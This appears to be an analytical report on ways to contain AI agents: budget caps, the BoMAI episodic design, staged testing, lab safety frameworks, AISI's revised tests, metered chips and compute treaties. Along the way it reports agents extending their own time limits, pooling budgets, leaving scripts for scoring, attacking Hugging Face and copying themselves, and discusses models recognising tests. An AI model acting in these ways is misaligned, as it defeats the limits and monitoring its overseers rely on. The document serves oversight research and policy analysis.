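The simplest limit is a budget. Most agent programs stop after a maximum number of steps, and an operator can cap an agent's running time or spending. An agent with $100 can rent an A100 GPU for 50 to 100 hours at $1 to $2 an hour.

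Such caps reduce what agents can achieve. AISI found that raising the compute caps in its tests changes how capable agents appear and how difficult a task they can solve. A test capped at 1,000 steps, for example, is therefore a poor guide to what the same agent can do in 10,000.

A cap works only if the agent can't change it. Sakana's AI Scientist extended its own time limit, which was set in code it could edit. The cap must also cover everything the agent starts, or the agent could stay within its budget while a subagent ran without one.

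Limiting each agent's budget doesn't stop a group of agents from pooling their budgets. In OpenAI's July test, one agent passed its notes to another that had the same task and more of its budget left. If 1,200 agents can take 1,000 steps each and share what they learn, the group has 1.2 million steps. A single budget for the whole group would solve this, but the host would have to know which agents were working together, which OpenAI didn't know.

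### An agent that cares only about the current episode

Another approach is to give the agent a goal that gaining power outside its host wouldn't help it achieve. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents a theoretical design for such an agent, called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). The design responds to the problem that a reinforcement learning agent that maximises reward over its whole future could do best by seizing control of whatever supplies the reward and stopping anyone from interfering.

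BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, and works in episodes with a fixed number of steps. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave the room while the door is closed. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step earns a reward of 0. The next episode begins only when an operator returns and starts it.

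At step j of an episode with m steps, BoMAI maximises

V = E[r(j) + r(j+1) + … + r(m)]

where r is the reward at each step. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, and after 60 of them BoMAI expects a reward of 0.8 for each of the remaining 40. Staying in the room is then worth 32. If it persuaded the operator to go out and build it a data centre, the door would open, the episode would end, and V would be 0. The data centre could earn it rewards only in later episodes, which BoMAI ignores. In terms of the earlier comparison, V(out) is below V(stay), so no chance of success is high enough to justify an attempt.

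This removes BoMAI's motive to influence the outside world, but BoMAI can still influence it, because the operator can leave with a plan that BoMAI wrote and carry it out. BoMAI's reward doesn't depend on whether the plan does harm. BoMAI also has an incentive to give answers that seem correct to the operator, even if they aren't. Cohen and colleagues consider this a safer kind of failure, because people can find a faulty answer and try again.

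### What the theorem assumes

BoMAI has to learn how its rewards arise, and it might learn something false. It might conclude that the reward is the number the operator types, or that it is the number in a particular memory cell, which somebody could change after the operator leaves. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both explanations fit the past equally well. An agent that believed the second might try to trick the operator into getting someone to tamper with the cell.

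Cohen and colleagues therefore give less weight to models that need more memory to predict what happens during an episode:

weight ∝ β^ℓ

Here ℓ is the number of memory cells the model uses during an episode, and β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is 0.01, a model that needs three more cells than another starts with a millionth of the other's weight. Models can use unlimited memory between episodes. A model that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens needs to track only the room during an episode, so it should need fewer cells than one that also tracks events outside.

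They call a model benign if the rewards in an episode don't depend on anything outside the room that the agent's actions in that episode caused. Their theorem is that as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI will eventually use only benign models approaches 1. The proof assumes that nobody tampers with the computer, and makes two larger assumptions:

1. BoMAI's list of possible models includes a perfectly accurate one.
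2. Any model that is accurate enough but not benign uses more memory during an episode than the perfectly accurate one.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that, under the first assumption, BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some episodes while it is learning. But that assumption makes BoMAI impossible to build, because it would have to simulate the whole world and many alternatives to it.

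The second assumption is plausible but unproven. In support of it, Cohen and colleagues found that programs scoring above the median on a public reinforcement learning leaderboard used more memory in larger environments. Those environments are extremely simple compared with a room containing a person.

The theorem also doesn't specify the episode after which BoMAI is very likely to be harmless, so a host wouldn't know when that point had been reached. A follow-up paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), offers only informal arguments about the episodes before then.

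The design suggests a practical rule of settling an agent's score before its actions can affect anything outside. OpenAI's test instead ran the scorer after an agent had finished, which gave agents a reason to leave scripts behind. Changing the order would remove that reason for an agent that cares only about its own score. But some of OpenAI's agents crashed their own runs while gathering information for the group, so rewarding a system one episode at a time doesn't guarantee that it will care only about the current episode, which BoMAI does by definition. The rule is also hard to apply to a coding agent, which must use other machines before anyone can judge its work.

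### Running in stages

A host that can't remove the motive can increase an agent's compute gradually and test it at each stage. Suppose an agent is safe with 10^3 units of compute and the host eventually wants to give it 10^9. If each stage has k times the compute of the last, the number of tests is

n = log(10^6) / log(k), rounded up

The agent may become dangerous just after it passes a test. The host won't find out until the next test, when the agent could have up to k times the compute it had when it became dangerous.

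| Increase per stage | Tests | Largest overshoot | Total compute, if each stage starts afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 6 | 10 times | 1.1 × 10^9 |
| Fourfold | 10 | 4 times | 1.3 × 10^9 |
| Twofold | 20 | 2 times | 2 × 10^9 |

Testing a model more often as it improves is safer but takes more work. The policy Anthropic adopted in October 2024 required full tests whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra hardware. The policy also required tests after six months of improvements made after the main training. The previous version had set that interval at three months, but Anthropic lengthened it because frequent testing took up time that staff could have spent on better tests.

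The original policy had also required a sixfold buffer, meaning that the tests were supposed to give a warning while a model still had only a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. Because tests were due at every fourfold increase in effective compute, at least one should have fallen within that buffer. But Anthropic (2026) admits in its account of the policy's first year that it couldn't predict such buffers with confidence using its techniques, and that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish one. The 2024 version of the policy dropped the sixfold figure.

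Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses for models that are significantly more capable. METR found that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. If that continues, they will grow about 1.8-fold between reports three months apart and 3.2-fold between reports six months apart.

### How staged running can fail

Staged running assumes that each test provides evidence about the next stage. *Declare and Justify* (2024) points out that people can test existing models directly but can only infer what future ones will be able to do. An ability that appears suddenly between two stages will give no warning. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that tests establish only a lower bound on the abilities of even the model being tested. Success at a task proves that the model has an ability, but failure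 may only mean that the testers didn't find the right way to bring it out.

The agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a dangerous agent recognises 90 percent of tests and behaves well in those, but is caught by the rest. Six independent tests would catch it 47 percent of the time, and 20 would catch it 88 percent of the time. But if all the tests share a feature that gives them away, an agent that knows this feature will pass all 20. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its analysis that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models might notice tests more often than Anthropic believes.

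Tests also become less informative as models improve. A commentary on that report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning models score too close to the maximum for the tests to reveal further improvement. A host that relied on them would learn little about the next stage of improvement.

### What the companies have promised

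Several companies have written down which abilities would make them change how they build or run their models. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), at least 12 companies had such frameworks by November 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026 and was still current in December. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 have similar thresholds for automated AI research:

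| Company | Threshold | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation | Ambitious security projects, full records of critical development work, alignment assessments and risk reports with outside review |
| OpenAI, "High" | A model helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant | Stronger security |
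| OpenAI, "Critical" | A model can fully automate AI research, or a generation of progress takes a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Models have made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, or could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Stronger security and a documented safety case before large-scale use |

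Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example of what doubling the rate of progress means. Suppose that in a normal year, training compute triples and training methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two such years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to do this, because progress also depends on other things.

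In July, Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not apply if AI was greatly speeding up research but overall progress was steady or slowing. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and it argues that a steady trend could simply continue. But a company could come to depend heavily on automated researchers without crossing the threshold if AI was offsetting a slowdown from other causes, such as a shortage of new chips. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

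### Is self-replication still a trigger?

Self-replication no longer triggers stricter safeguards by itself under any of the three frameworks. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a threshold for it, but in October 2024 the company replaced this with a checkpoint that would lead to more tests and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that the level of ability it had first considered did not require the stricter safeguards. The four thresholds in its current policy concern two kinds of chemical and biological weapons work, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

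OpenAI's 2025 framework lists self-replication only as a subject for further research. Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, had a threshold for agents that could acquire resources and run copies of themselves on rented hardware, but later versions left it out.

There is a case for these changes, since a small model that copies itself onto a rented server may do little damage, and copying requires many of the same skills as ordinary technical work. But a developer can apply its safeguards only to models on machines it controls, so none of them would apply to a copy elsewhere. The companies also made the changes before Air and colleagues' break-in experiments in 2026.

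### The promise to pause

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Anthropic dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop while its competitors continued.

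The new policy gives a fuller version of this argument. If careful developers pause and others don't, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic now promises to delay development as needed in two situations:

- It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
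- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of that kind. It will then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk.

Neither promise applies when several companies are closely matched and at least one is careless, which is when competition puts the most pressure on safety. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the decision to the company. In June 2026 it called for an industry-wide pause, provided that several well-resourced labs in several countries agreed to stop on the same terms. Nolan thought this unlikely because the companies were racing one another and three were preparing to go public.

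### Anthropic reaches its own threshold

Anthropic has since tested whether it could recognise the threshold for automated research in time. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of a document that Anthropic filed with the US financial regulator before its share sale. In October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its progress until afterwards. In early November it added that this had already happened. On 9 November it published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it called this uncertain. The next day it announced that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

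Staged running is supposed to limit this kind of overshoot. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low in mid-July, but that the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the unredacted report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the required 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed the threshold.

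Forecasts let Anthropic act before results arrive, whereas a benchmark measures models whose research is already complete. But Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them, so outsiders can't check the forecast. Meeting the threshold also doesn't require Anthropic to stop, and the company was still "evaluating the implications" when it filed the document.

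### Low risk because of limited ability

In October, METR had reviewed another section of the same report, on the danger that Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work or cause other catastrophic harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training would prevent harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

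Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal report and described their review as fairly lightweight, so their agreement is a judgment on Anthropic's reasoning more than an independent test of its models. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

The argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited gets weaker as models improve, and Anthropic's policy allows for this. A developer's case for safety may at first rely heavily on what its models can't do. Later, it will probably need restrictions on what they can access inside the company and evidence that they aren't inclined to deceive or sabotage. If that evidence doesn't improve as fast as the models, the case will fail even if no model has yet done anything catastrophic.

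### How AISI changed its tests

AISI's incident in July showed how a limit can become outdated. Its agents had open access to the internet because AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models. AISI acknowledged that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests and promised three changes before resuming them:

- **Internet access.** Staff must justify access for each test, and finer controls determine what agents can reach.
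- **Live monitoring.** AISI can flag or block actions outside the scope of a test as they happen. In July it had only general security monitoring, which took three days to raise the alarm.
- **Test design.** Testers assume that a capable model may try to go beyond its task, and limit in advance how far it could get. They also check that agents can solve the task in the intended way.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that the institute had made all three changes and could resume most of its testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cybersecurity tests.

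The new rules address the causes AISI identified, but it is too early to know how well they work. They also make the tests less realistic. AISI had allowed internet access because real attackers have it, and an agent tested without it may seem less dangerous than it is. The finer controls are meant to keep some of that realism.

AISI's rules apply only to its own tests. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) finds that progress has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, especially during development, but it proposes shared standards rather than requirements.

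### Chips that need permission to run

Because a company can change its own rules, some people want limits that it can't lift by itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is among those who favour legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on how ready its developers are to restrain it at signs of trouble, and on whether anyone can make them do so. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to propose policies on the speed of research and the release of dangerous models.

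*Crypto-fed Computation*, a LessWrong post, proposes building the limit into AI chips so that they need a steady supply of cryptographic keys. Each key would work only once and allow a certain number of operations. If a key allowed 10^18 operations and a chip performed 4 × 10^14 a second, the chip would need a new key about every 42 minutes. Without one, it would stop or become very slow. Whoever issued the keys could see how much computation was happening and end it by issuing no more keys.

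Metered chips have the advantage of stopping by default. Today a host has to notice a problem before it can act, and OpenAI did not realise for days that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. With metered chips, an agent that escaped to another data centre would run out of keys unless it could also take over the source of the keys.

However, a key shows how much a chip computes but not the purpose of the computation. OpenAI would have kept supplying keys throughout the attack, because it thought it was running an ordinary test. A chip might also request extra keys and save them, though the post suggests that designers could prevent this. Adoption is the larger obstacle, because the chips would cost more and few buyers want hardware that someone else can switch off. Anyone who wanted to avoid control could use ordinary chips, which already exist in enormous numbers. The post suggests that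 governments could require metering as a condition of subsidies or exports, but leaves open whether a technical flaw would defeat the scheme.

### Red lines on copying and self-improvement

An international red line would forbid certain AI acts or abilities in every country. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. A wider appeal in September 2025 asked governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026.

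A rule that bound every company would address Anthropic's argument about pausing, because no company would fall behind its competitors by obeying it. Such a rule could also be simpler to apply than a judgment about overall risk. If a model sets up an unauthorised copy of itself on someone else's server, the copy is clear evidence of a violation.

The Beijing wording covers what a system is able to do, and on that reading existing models already violate it. Models that anyone can download have copied themselves in laboratories, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies. A rule against the act itself would be more realistic but would depend on what counts as approval. In Air and colleagues' experiment, researchers instructed only the first agent in the chain, so people could reasonably disagree about whether the researchers had approved the third copy.

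Self-improvement is even harder to define. A ban on all help from AI agents would stop much current AI research, while a ban on full automation would take effect only at the end of a gradual process. Anthropic has revised its definition of the threshold twice since February, even though it can examine its own records. International inspectors would have to apply a definition to companies that might not want them to succeed.

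### Caps on computing power

A cap on compute avoids the problem of defining self-improvement because it limits hardware, which inspectors can count. Existing laws mostly use compute to decide which developers have extra duties. The European Union, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, but it doesn't forbid training above that level. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, proposed a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips.

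If each H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so almost any forbidden run would need a registered cluster. The treaty would also cover the machines that run a model with 5 trillion parameters, which needs more than 60 H100s, but not those that run small replicators such as Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which needs only two.

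A fixed cap slows progress without stopping it, because software keeps improving on fixed hardware. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, compute and training methods each improve threefold. Over five years, that gives

with both: 9^5 ≈ 59,000 times the effective compute

with compute capped: 3^5 = 243 times the effective compute

The cap would remove more than 99 percent of the growth. The share could be even higher, since researchers would have less compute for the experiments that lead to better methods. But as methods improved, anything that took ten times the permitted compute when the cap took effect would fit under it about two years later. To stay effective, the cap would have to fall by about two-thirds every year. It would then affect more and more ordinary users, who would have reason to oppose it.

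A limit on training also does not restrict how long people run the finished model. AISI found that agents can do more with larger budgets, so developers could make up for some of the lost training by letting models work longer on each task. A treaty could cap the rate of computation in each data centre as well, but that would restrict all uses of the hardware, including harmless ones.
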